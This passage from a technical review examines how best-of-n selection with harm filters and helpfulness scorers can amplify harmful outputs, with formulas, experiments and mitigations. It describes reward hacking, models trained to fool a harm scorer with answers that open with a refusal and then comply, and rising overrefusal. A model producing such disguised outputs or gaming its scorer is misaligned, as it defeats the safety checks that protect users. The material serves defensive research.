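
The second row shows reward hacking, and the third shows what Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". Their method for choosing n, HedgeTune, searches for the single turning point.

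However, the theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose a safety scorer ranks a base model's answers, and the harmful ones are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%. The selected answer is harmful 20% of the time with one candidate, 30% with three, less than 3% with 25, and 63% with 1,000. The harm rate changes direction twice, even though all the theorem's conditions hold.

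The conclusion is correct if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Best-of-n gradually shifts weight toward the top of the ranking, so a single peak in true reward along the ranking produces at most one peak in average true reward as n grows. In the example, harm changes direction more than once. An operator who tested only up to 25 candidates would conclude that drawing more makes the system safer.

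In experiments, Khalaf and colleagues used a gold reward model to train small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Selecting with some proxies produced the usual pattern, in which answers improved up to a point and then got worse. Other proxies disagreed with the gold model so badly that the best policy was not to select at all.

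### How many candidates the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* provides one. With M training comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The proof treats each answer's quality as a random draw from a normal distribution and assumes that only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt.

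Each term in the formula is a separate limit. With a spread in quality of σ, moving K nats from the base model can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect scorer. The second limit is data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. The selector can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant answers.

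The researchers also describe how to get close to these limits by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers. This uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. About p√(2M) of them are then relevant to a given prompt.

The number of candidates worth drawing therefore grows at a rate between √M and M. With 100,000 comparisons, all relevant to every prompt, that number would be very roughly between 450 and 200,000. To make good use of ten times as many candidates, a developer would need between ten and a hundred times as much data. The extra gain would be small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

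To test the formula, the researchers trained their 0.6- to 4-billion-parameter proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so this test barely separates the two. The larger proxies supported √log M more clearly. Under either curve, the returns on data shrink quickly. Curves based on √M and M fitted much worse, explaining 80% and 57%.

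These limits are far above the 4 to 64 candidates that most systems draw, but they are lower for narrow, dangerous topics. If only one answer in 1,000 were relevant to a question about a particular poison, 100,000 comparisons would cover at most about 200 relevant answers. The pairwise method would be expected to rank fewer than one relevant answer. A harm scorer with a large training set could therefore still have too little data on the most dangerous subjects to support much selection.

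### When bad answers have more variable scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the clearest account of why selection eventually fails, using problems with definite right answers. It treats best-of-n as a contest between right and wrong answers, in which the system succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

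With few candidates, the group with the higher average score usually wins. With many, the group with the wider spread wins, because its highest scores grow faster. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions and right answers have the higher average. If wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy at first improves and then declines toward zero. The two groups' top scores are about level when

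n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and spread for right answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for wrong ones. If right answers lead by one point on average and the spreads are 1.0 and 1.4, the crossover comes at about 23 candidates. With spreads of 1.0 and 1.2, it comes at about 270,000. The formula is only an approximation and does not give the exact best n, but it shows how much a small difference in spread can matter.

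Yano and colleagues tested the idea with six reward models and 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases, accuracy fell as n grew, even though a larger set of candidates was more likely to contain a right answer.

With an imperfect scorer, the chance of failure can also fall much more slowly as n grows than the perfect-scorer formula implies. It may shrink only as a power of n instead of exponentially, so each doubling of the number of candidates removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures.

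Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks for future work, but harmless and harmful answers could compete in the same way. Harmful answers might well have more variable safety scores, since some are blatant and others are subtle. If harmless answers scored three points higher on average, with a spread of 1 compared with 2 for harmful answers, the top harmful score would overtake the top harmless score at about 90 candidates. This would happen sooner on a hostile prompt, where most candidates are harmful.

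### Why average quality is a poor guide to harm

The experiments on overoptimization mostly measure average quality, which can improve while serious harm becomes more common. In the earlier example, the scorer overrated one answer in 1,000. If those overrated answers were the harmful ones, going from one candidate to 100 would raise the chance of releasing a harmful answer from 0.1% to about 10%. The average gold score would still rise substantially unless those answers had very low gold scores.

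A similar problem affects the training of AI agents. *TAP* (2026) describes tasks in which acting immediately is efficient but causes harm in about 10% of episodes. Checking first nearly always prevents the harm. Acting immediately earned a higher average reward across all episodes, and training made the agents check less often. An operator who chooses n by average score could make the same mistake, although these results come from training rather than selection.

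Users also probe a safety system on purpose. Kwa and colleagues used random sampling to learn about errors on ordinary text, but an attacker looks for prompts that produce unusual text. An attacker may be able to get a misleading answer by asking for one, even if the base model would almost never write one unprompted.

The base model could also learn to exploit the scorer. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones. Current models are far more capable, so the 2022 results are little evidence that they won't manipulate a scorer.

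### What exploiting a harm scorer looks like

Selecting too strongly for safety most obviously leads to evasive answers, even when the scorer makes no errors. Adding a helpfulness score counters this but introduces another risk. Wachi and colleagues show that a system that filters answers for safety and then ranks them by helpfulness can select harmful ones, even as both scorers' average errors shrink to zero.

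The more dangerous result is a harmful answer that looks safe. It might open with a refusal, include warnings, or sound like a careful professional, and still give the user what they asked for. If the scorer relies on these surface features, ranking by harm will favor the harmful answers that best imitate safe ones.

The closest measurements come from reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to get good scores from a harm scorer. In most runs, the scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, checked for harmful answers that the scorer had confidently rated safe. The table shows the results for Llama. Before training, attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded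 28.7% of the time.

| Scorer and reward | Missed harm, as a share of answers to harmful prompts | HarmBench success after training, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | Fell from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main run | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Jev, yes or no | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| WildGuard, probability | Flat according to Qwen3Guard; rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run according to gpt-oss | 4.0%, 6.3% |

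When the training reward was Jev's probability, the amount of harm Jev missed, measured with Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs across the two models. But in most runs, missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed.

Results were worse with the same scorer's yes-or-no verdict. Missed harm rose in both runs, but attack success on HarmBench fell, so an operator relying on that benchmark alone would have seen only an improvement. As measured by Qwen3Guard, the increase in missed harm was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was five to seven percentage points. The second checker showed no significant change on those prompts.

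The WildGuard results come closest to the disguised answer described above. Most answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so a second guard model would have caught few of them. The model under training seems to have learned the shortcut that *When Refusal Looks Safe* describes. However, the increase was significant in only one run, and nobody checked those answers by hand.

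Cruder reassurance was less effective. Appending a claim of safety or an appeal to authority to a harmful answer rarely changed Jev's verdict.

Qwen also became more evasive with the probability reward. Its refusal rate on a set of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other, while Llama's fell. Both models lost most comparisons with their untrained versions on general helpfulness, but rewarding helpfulness on harmless prompts removed most of that loss.

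### How reliable the measurements are

A rise in missed harm may partly reflect errors by the models that measure it. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from the end of two of the Llama runs. Among answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13% received a final human label of harmful. The automated checks had overstated missed harm by a factor of seven to nine. The two labelers often disagreed and never both labeled the same confidently passed answer harmful, so much of what the scorer "missed" was ambiguous.

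More capable judges also missed most of the harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. The final human labels identified ten such answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one. On a separate benchmark with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers, and Llama Guard 3 missed half of those 30. If the two models' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three. Checking a selected answer with a second model may therefore reveal much less than that model's published accuracy suggests.

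Best-of-n would probably exploit the same weaknesses less than reinforcement learning does, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely, whereas 300 rounds of training can make a rare behavior common. That limit offers little protection if an attacker can get the base model to refuse and then comply just by asking for that format, because most candidates may then be disguised this way before selection begins.

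## When a safety filter is followed by ranking for helpfulness

Filter-then-rank stops a high helpfulness score from outweighing a high harm score, but only for answers the filter catches. When a user asks for something dangerous, the harmful answers that get through may also look the most helpful.

Wachi and colleagues call it "safety hacking" when a system releases an answer that passes the learned filter but violates the true safety standard. A fallback doesn't count, because nothing harmful reaches the user. They distinguish contamination, the harmful share of accepted answers, from amplification, any increase in that share caused by the ranking.

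Suppose the filter accepts 40 of every 100 answers, and one of those 40 is harmful. A system that picks an accepted answer at random will release a harmful one 2.5% of the time, whatever the value of n. A system that picks the accepted answer with the highest helpfulness score could release a harmful one almost always or almost never, depending on whether harmful answers score highest.

### How the highest scores decide the outcome

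For a given prompt and any helpfulness score t, let S(t) be the probability that a single answer from the base model is harmless, passes the filter and scores above t. Let H(t) be the probability that the answer is harmful, passes the filter and scores above t.

The system is certain to release a harmful answer if at least one accepted harmful candidate scores above t and no accepted harmless one does. The chance that no accepted harmless candidate scores above t is (1 − S(t))^n. Subtracting the chance that no accepted candidate of either kind does gives a lower limit:

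P(harmful answer released) ≥ (1 − S(t))^n − (1 − S(t) − H(t))^n

In the opposite case, a harmless candidate scores above t and no harmful one does, so the system is certain to release a harmless answer. This gives an upper limit:

P(harmful answer released) ≤ 1 − (1 − H(t))^n + (1 − S(t) − H(t))^n

If S(t) is 0.1% and H(t) is 1%, a system with 100 candidates releases a harmful answer between 57% and 96% of the time. Every t gives a valid lower and upper limit, so an analyst can try many values and keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

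In the simplest case, no accepted harmless answer can score above t. S(t) is then zero, and the lower limit becomes 1 − (1 − H(t))^n. If 1% of the base model's answers are harmful, pass the filter and score above every harmless one, the chance of releasing a harmful answer is at least 15% with 16 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

The same thing can happen when harmless answers have no maximum score. On average, n × S(t) harmless candidates and n × H(t) harmful ones pass the filter and score above t. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing harm approaches 100% if t can rise with n so that the first number shrinks to zero while the second grows without limit. This condition is met, for example, when the helpfulness scorer's errors have roughly normal upper tails, with a wider spread on harmful answers than on harmless ones. Yano and colleagues describe a similar contest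 between right and wrong answers, but here only answers accepted by the filter compete.

A better filter only delays this outcome. The highest of m normally distributed scores grows roughly as the spread times √(2 log m). If one answer in 1,000 is both harmful and accepted, n candidates include about n/1,000 such answers, so log m for them is log n − 6.9. Subtracting 6.9 matters less as n grows, while the advantage from the harmful answers' wider spread stays the same.

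### Why low average errors are not enough

A safety filter and a helpfulness scorer can each have a small average error and still select a harmful answer together. Wachi and colleagues show this with a model that can write only two answers, a harmless one and a harmful one with a small probability ε. The filter scores the harmful answer exactly at the cutoff, so it passes. The two answers are equally helpful, but the helpfulness scorer overrates the harmful one by a small amount ξ, its only error. The harmful answer is therefore chosen whenever it appears among the candidates.

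With a cutoff of b, the two scorers have root-mean-square errors of b√ε and ξ√ε. If ε is one in 10,000, b is 0.5 and ξ is 0.1, these errors are only 0.005 and 0.001, but a system that draws 30,000 candidates still releases the harmful answer 95% of the time.

With 16 candidates, however, it does so only 0.16% of the time. Very low contamination is therefore a small risk at the values of n that most systems use, but contamination of 1% or more is a much greater concern.

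### A simulation of the mechanism

Wachi and colleagues simulated a base model with a safety filter. Of the model's answers, 39% were harmless and accepted, 1% were harmful and accepted, and 60% were correctly rejected. The true quality of the accepted answers was 0.8 for harmless ones and 0.2 for harmful ones. The helpfulness scorer added random errors with a spread of 0.2 for harmless answers and 1.0 for harmful ones.

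The share of released answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, while average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the released answer was chosen at random from the accepted ones, the harm rate stayed near its original level. Most of the increase comes at values of n larger than those ordinarily used. The same settings imply a harm rate of about 3% with 16 candidates, 10% with 64 and 30% with 256.

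When the researchers gave harmless and harmful answers the same error spread of 0.2, the harm rate fell to zero by 32 candidates, because harmless answers were better on average and harmful ones no longer had errors large enough to rank first. A spread of 0.6 for harmful answers produced a harm rate of 70% at 8,192 candidates. Drawing more candidates can therefore make the same filter appear very effective or ineffective, depending on the scorer that follows it.

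### The test with language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues collected 714 prompts from three public sets of harmful requests, plus 179 for calibration. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 then accepted only the answers it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. On the calibration prompts, it accepted 83% of answers.

The researchers ranked the accepted answers with Beaver, the helpfulness scorer from the Safe RLHF project. They counted a released answer as harmful if the HarmBench classifier, a third model, flagged it. They repeated the selection with 100 random orderings of the candidates so that the results for small n did not depend on which answers came first.

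Excluding cases where the filter rejected every candidate, the share of selections that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. To find out why, the researchers split the harmful selections into two groups. In the first, no harmless candidate had passed the filter, so any selection would have been harmful. In the second, at least one harmless candidate had passed, but a harmful one had a higher helpfulness score.

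| Filter and helpfulness scorer | Candidates | Harmful selections | No harmless candidate available | Harmful candidate outscored a harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

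With 256 candidates, the system almost always had a harmless answer to choose, but Beaver's ranking more than canceled out the benefit of drawing more. A helpfulness scorer that ranked harmless answers first would have reduced harmful selections to 1.6% with the same filter.

Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with ShieldGemma as the filter, setting its cutoff to accept about the same share of answers. The pattern was the same, but the total rose by only 2.7 percentage points. The standard errors of the two rates were 1.0 and 1.3 points, and the researchers treat this result as supporting evidence only. Counting only released answers understates the change, because the share of prompts with no accepted answer fell from 14% to 1%. As a share of all prompts, harmful selections rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

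GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, also rated the selected answers, giving low marks to both unsafe and useless ones. In the main test with Llama Guard and Beaver, GPT-5-mini's ratings fell as n grew, while Beaver's scores rose.

### Why a different scorer reversed the result

Replacing Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer general-purpose reward model, reversed the trend, with harmful selections falling from 9.1% with one candidate to 6.8% with 256. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the harm labels were the same, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. Among accepted answers, harmful ones were more likely than harmless ones to get very high scores from Beaver, but less likely to get them from Skywork.

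The two models' training probably explains much of this. Beaver was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons of Dai and colleagues, which did not cover harm, so it is likely to rank a complete answer to a dangerous request above a refusal.

Skywork was trained on 26 million comparisons of overall preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version scored 96.7 on the safety section of one benchmark and 82.8 on a harmlessness test designed for best-of-n. It therefore measures harm to some extent and works as a second safety check after the filter. It may also rank more refusals highly, but the experiment's reported results don't show how helpful its selections were.

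An operator could deliberately add a check for harm to the ranking step. Filter-then-rank ignores the harm score once an answer has passed, so it treats an answer just inside the cutoff the same as a plainly safe one. Subtracting a weighted harm score from the helpfulness score, as Chittepu and colleagues do, would penalize the borderline answer. This wouldn't catch a harmful answer that the harm scorer confidently rates as safe, although a different harm scorer might. It also wouldn't make a larger n reliably better. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that selection with a combined score may fail to find the best answer, even with unlimited candidates, when the reward and cost models contain errors.

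### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues propose a selection rule that limits amplification, adapting an idea from Huang and colleagues. Instead of always releasing the top-scoring answer, constrained pessimistic sampling picks an accepted answer at random, with better odds for higher scores:

1. Draw n candidates and discard those that fail the filter. If none pass, return the fallback.
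2. Clip the helpfulness scores to a fixed range, so that any score above the range counts as the maximum.
3. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is its clipped score. Choose λ so that the weights average one.
4. Pick a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The setting β controls how cautious the rule is. If four accepted candidates have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their chances of selection are:

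| β | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 16% | 22% | 28% | 34% |

The weights maximize the average clipped score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared difference between the weights and one. The divergence grows as the rule concentrates on fewer answers, so a very small β reproduces ordinary best-of-n and a very large one comes close to random selection.

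No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the clipping range. Ranking can therefore multiply the contamination by at most that factor, however many candidates the system draws. Wachi and colleagues state their main guarantee in a different form. If κ is the contamination, the chance that a released answer is harmful is at most

κ + √(R × κ × (1 − κ) / β)

In the simulation, κ was 2.5% and R was 4. With β set to 1, the formula gives a limit of 34%, and the maximum weight gives a tighter limit of 12.5%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n up to 8,192. With β set to 0.02, it reached 15% at 8,192 candidates because the rule behaved much more like best-of-n.

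In the language-model test with Beaver as the scorer, the cautious rule kept the rate of harmful selections closer to that of random selection than best-of-n did. But with Skywork as the scorer and 256 candidates, the cautious rule released harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n. Skywork tended to rank harmless answers higher, and the rule lost some of that safety benefit because it limits every departure from random selection, including helpful ones.

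The rule therefore protects against a bad scorer, but with a good scorer it makes the released answers both less safe and less helpful. It also does not lower the share of harmful answers among those the filter accepts. If that share is 9%, even the most cautious setting releases a harmful answer about 9% of the time.

### How reliable the harm labels are

The mathematical results don't depend on any particular classifier, but the percentages in the language-model test do. *HarmBench* (2024) trained its classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B, to recognize successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared it with human majority votes on 596 answers from the classifier's own validation set. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless.

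The HarmBench classifier did worse in other tests. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran it and Llama Guard 3 on the same 100 human-labeled answers, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers and flagged 22% of the harmless ones, while Llama Guard missed 4% and flagged 12%. On that small sample, the classifier used as ground truth was less accurate than Llama Guard, the filter it was used to evaluate.

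An answer counts as safety hacking only when Llama Guard accepts it and the HarmBench classifier flags it. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are harmful and the two models make errors independently at the rates Eiras and colleagues measured. Llama Guard would accept 20 harmful answers and 440 harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier would then flag about 18 of those harmful answers and 97 of the harmless ones, so only 15% of the answers counted as safety hacking would actually be harmful.

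The estimate depends heavily on the filter's miss rate. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and flagged 4.8% of harmless ones, averaged over several benchmarks. With those rates, 59% of the apparent safety hacking would be real. These rates don't apply directly to the experiment, which used a stricter cutoff and different answers, and the two models' errors are probably not independent. Even so, the true rates of harm could be well below the reported 9.1% and 13.4%. Lee and colleagues found a similar overstatement when people checked their automated labels.

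*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested the HarmBench classifier on answers that another judge had already flagged, half of which people considered harmful and half harmless. For undisguised requests, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58% depending on which model wrote the answers, when guessing would give 50%. These cases were deliberately difficult, but answers on which a filter and a judge disagree are likely to be difficult too. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) also found, in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, that one attack's reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which model judged it.

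Labeling errors may explain part of the rise with Beaver. A constant rate of false alarms would not produce a rise, because it would affect every n in much the same way. However, Beaver may prefer answers that engage with the request, and the classifier may wrongly flag those more often than refusals. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a user asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices, and the model explained how to investigate a compromised wallet, which a judge counted as a successful attack. If Beaver ranks many such answers highly, part of the rise is an artifact. The comparison with Skywork doesn't rule this out, because Skywork might rank the same answers lower. The fall in GPT-5-mini's ratings is some evidence that the answers really got worse, but human labels for the selected answers would be much better evidence, and the paper reports none.

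The percentages also don't carry over directly to a real product, because all the prompts came from collections of harmful requests. Ordinary questions would give the ranking far fewer harmful answers to amplify. The test used one small base model and a maximum n of 256. Most systems draw fewer samples than that, but 256 is too few to test the prediction that harm eventually becomes almost certain, or to show that Skywork would remain safe at higher values of n. Wachi and colleagues say the Skywork result carries no such guarantee.

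### What to measure before raising n

To choose n, a designer needs to know both the filter's miss rate and how the helpfulness scorer ranks the harmful answers that get through. The most direct test is to run the whole system at several values of n and compare it with random selection among the same accepted candidates. If harm rises with n under ranking but not under random selection, the scorer is amplifying the filter's mistakes, and replacing the scorer may help more than tightening the cutoff. If most of the harm comes from prompts with no harmless candidate, the designer needs a better filter or base model.

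Wachi and colleagues also give a test that uses the highest scores. If n × H(t) is at most α and n × S(t) is at least γ, the chance of releasing harm is at most α + e^(−γ). Suppose that, on one prompt, 5% of the base model's answers are harmless, pass the filter and score above t, and 0.01% are harmful and do the same:

| Candidates | Expected harmless answers above t | Expected harmful answers above t | Upper limit on harm |
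|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 45% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.006 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 12.8 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 1,024 | 51.2 | 0.10 | 10% |

Drawing more candidates gives the system a better chance of finding a good harmless answer, but also more chances to draw a rare harmful one. The limit of 10% at 1,024 candidates means only that measurements at this t can no longer rule out a rise in harm. A higher t might give a better limit, but fewer answers score that high, so the designer would need a larger sample.

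The required sample can be very large. If no answer in a sample of M is at once harmful, accepted and above t, the designer can be about 95% confident that H(t) is below 3/M. Showing with that confidence that n × H(t) is below 1% therefore takes about 300 × n answers per prompt, or 76,800 for a system that draws 256 candidates. People would need to label only the accepted answers that score above t, about 3,800 in this example. Pooling prompts would reduce the work, but the average could then look good even if the highest-scoring answers to a few prompts were mostly harmful.

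## Methods that limit exploitation of the scorer

The simplest way to limit exploitation is to draw fewer candidates, but that gives up part of the benefit of selection. Researchers have looked for ways to draw many candidates while trusting the top score less, or to make the score more reliable. The main tests of these methods used mathematics, exam questions or general answer quality rather than harm. As before, a higher score from a harm scorer means a safer answer.

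### Softening the choice

Best-of-n always returns the candidate with the top score. Soft best-of-n picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues give the probability of picking candidate i as

P(i) = exp(λrᵢ) / (exp(λr₁) + exp(λr₂) + … + exp(λrₙ))

Here r is a candidate's score, and λ controls how strongly the scores affect selection. When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be selected, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

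The table applies the formula to the four candidates in the cleaning-products example. Each safety score is one minus the harm score.

| Candidate | Safety score | Chance at λ = 1 | Chance at λ = 5 | Chance at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to make the fumes worse | 0.30 | 15% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| Vague advice | 0.92 | 29% | 34% | 23% |
| Refusal | 0.98 | 30% | 46% | 75% |
| Good answer | 0.80 | 25% | 19% | 2% |

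Best-of-4 would always return the refusal. At λ = 5, the good answer has a reasonable chance of being returned, but the dangerous one is also returned 1.5% of the time, even though the scorer correctly rated it worst. An occasional mediocre answer does little damage when the goal is general quality, but in a safety system, sampling this way can release a response the scorer had already rated harmful. An operator would therefore want to apply a threshold filter first, as constrained pessimistic sampling does.

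Soft best-of-n approximates the exponential weighting that exactly solves problems like LARA's. Computing that weighting exactly would require scoring every possible answer, but *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) points out that the approximation's divergence from it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

### Randomizing the number of candidates

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative, Best-of-Poisson, with only one setting, μ. For each prompt, the system draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates. Since μ can be any positive number, an operator can adjust the strength of selection smoothly.

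With n candidates, the winner's percentile u has density n × u^(n−1). Averaging this over the possible values of n gives

density at u = (μu + 1) × e^(−μ(1 − u))

If μ is 3, the system draws four candidates on average, and the density rises from 0.05 at the bottom of the ranking to 4 at the top. Khalaf and colleagues compared this distribution with the exact exponential solution at the same average score and found that the two differed in KL divergence by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson therefore gets almost the highest proxy score possible for a given amount of change to the output.

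That is an advantage only if the proxy score is worth raising. The random number of candidates also creates a small safety problem. With μ at 3, about 5% of prompts get a single candidate, which the system releases regardless of its score. With μ at 15, this happens about once in three million prompts.

### Finding the turning point

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, chooses n, λ or μ from a set of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores could come from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model too expensive to run on every candidate. The method works in three steps:

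1. Replace each proxy score with its percentile.
2. For a trial setting, calculate whether a small increase would raise or lower the average true score.
3. Adjust the setting until a small increase would do neither.

For best-of-n, the second step uses the sign of this integral over all percentiles u, where g(u) is the true score at percentile u:

∫ g(u) × (1 + n × log u) × u^(n−1) du

The middle factor is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n), which is 0.94 for 16 candidates, and negative below it. Raising n slightly from 16 therefore shifts probability from answers below the 94th percentile to answers above it. This helps only if the answers that gain probability are better on average than those that lose it.

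Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true score proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), where u is an answer's percentile under the learned scorer, expressed as a fraction. The true score peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top, so the scorer ranks most answers correctly but is badly wrong about those it scores highest. With the peak scaled to 1, the average true score of the selected answer is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.50 with four, 0.68 with 12 or 13, 0.37 with 64 and 0.03 with 1,000. HedgeTune found exactly the number of candidates at which this average peaks.

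HedgeTune depends on a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that the curve turns at most once. The theorem does not hold for every scorer, and it does not cover soft best-of-n. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune looks for the λ at which true score and percentile stop being positively correlated among the selected answers, but Khalaf and colleagues found this calculation numerically unstable.

### What tuning achieved

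In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the truth. They reversed the scores at the top of the range, so that the best summaries there got the lowest proxy scores. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached 50 or so. Because the test used only one prompt, it could not show whether one value of λ suits many prompts.

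Khalaf and colleagues' second test used general instructions and very small scorers, with 44 million parameters. Tuned soft best-of-n only matched the peak reached with the best choice of n, but it stayed nearly level as n grew further, so tuning protected against drawing too many candidates. The rise and fall with increasing n was clearest for scorers trained on less data. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that such scorers may give a deceptive improvement at small n, which an operator could mistake for evidence that more candidates are safe.

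In a conference presentation, Khalaf and colleagues also report that tuning reduced reward hacking on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions, even with scorers with 8 billion parameters. All these tests measured correctness or general preference rather than harm.

### What the base model can supply

Tuning cannot select a good answer that the base model hardly ever writes. Huang and colleagues measure this limit with a coverage coefficient, which compares the base model with some better way of answering:

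C = average of (better policy's probability for an answer / base model's probability for it)

The average is over the better policy's answers. If the base harm rate is 0.99 and the better policy releases only the harmless 1% of the base model's answers, in the same relative proportions, C is 100. A larger C means the base model covers the good answers less well.

Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has a worst case in which its average true score falls short of the better policy's by at least ε√C / 4, where ε is the scorer's typical error. If scores run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.02 and C is 100, the shortfall can be at least 0.05. If only one answer in 10,000 is good, C rises to 10,000 and the shortfall can be at least 0.5, which makes the prompt close to hopeless for any selection method.

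Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee. Up to constant factors, its shortfall is at most

C × log(1/ε) / n + ε√n

The first term reflects the risk that the system has not drawn a good candidate and shrinks as n grows, while the second reflects the scorer's errors and grows with n. At the best n, the upper bound on the shortfall scales roughly as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues found cases where best-of-n can do no better. Reducing ε eightfold may therefore reduce the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n only fourfold, when a better rule could reduce it eightfold. This happens because n controls both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the scorer.

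Another approach is to improve the candidates themselves. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, report that their method increases coverage of high-quality answers and makes reward hacking less of a problem. Their tests included benchmarks for safety, helpfulness and reasoning.

### Giving very high scores less influence

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm in which a separate setting, β, determines how heavily selection relies on the scorer, so n can grow without increasing that reliance. The algorithm gives each response a weight that is zero below a floor score and rises linearly with the score above it. Wachi and colleagues later based constrained pessimistic sampling on this algorithm, using the same weights.

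The system first draws n candidates and uses their scores to set the floor so that the weights average one. It then goes through candidates in turn and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. It releases the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it releases one more draw, whatever its score. In a safety system, a refusal would be a better fallback.

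Weights that rise linearly with the score favor extreme scores much less than exponential weights do, so a scorer's largest overestimates have less effect. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, linear weights can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as it is under the base model. Exponential weights with the same β could make it up to about 22,000 times as likely, if the system could draw enough candidates. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, the shortfall stays within a limit however large n becomes. The best β is about ε/√C, but an operator usually knows neither ε nor C for a given prompt.

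The researchers tested the algorithm on school mathematics, competition mathematics and exam questions. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Both methods could draw up to 8,192 candidates, and the researchers chose the best β for the pessimistic algorithm.

| Scorer | Parameters | Change in accuracy, best-of-n | Change in accuracy, pessimistic algorithm |
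|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
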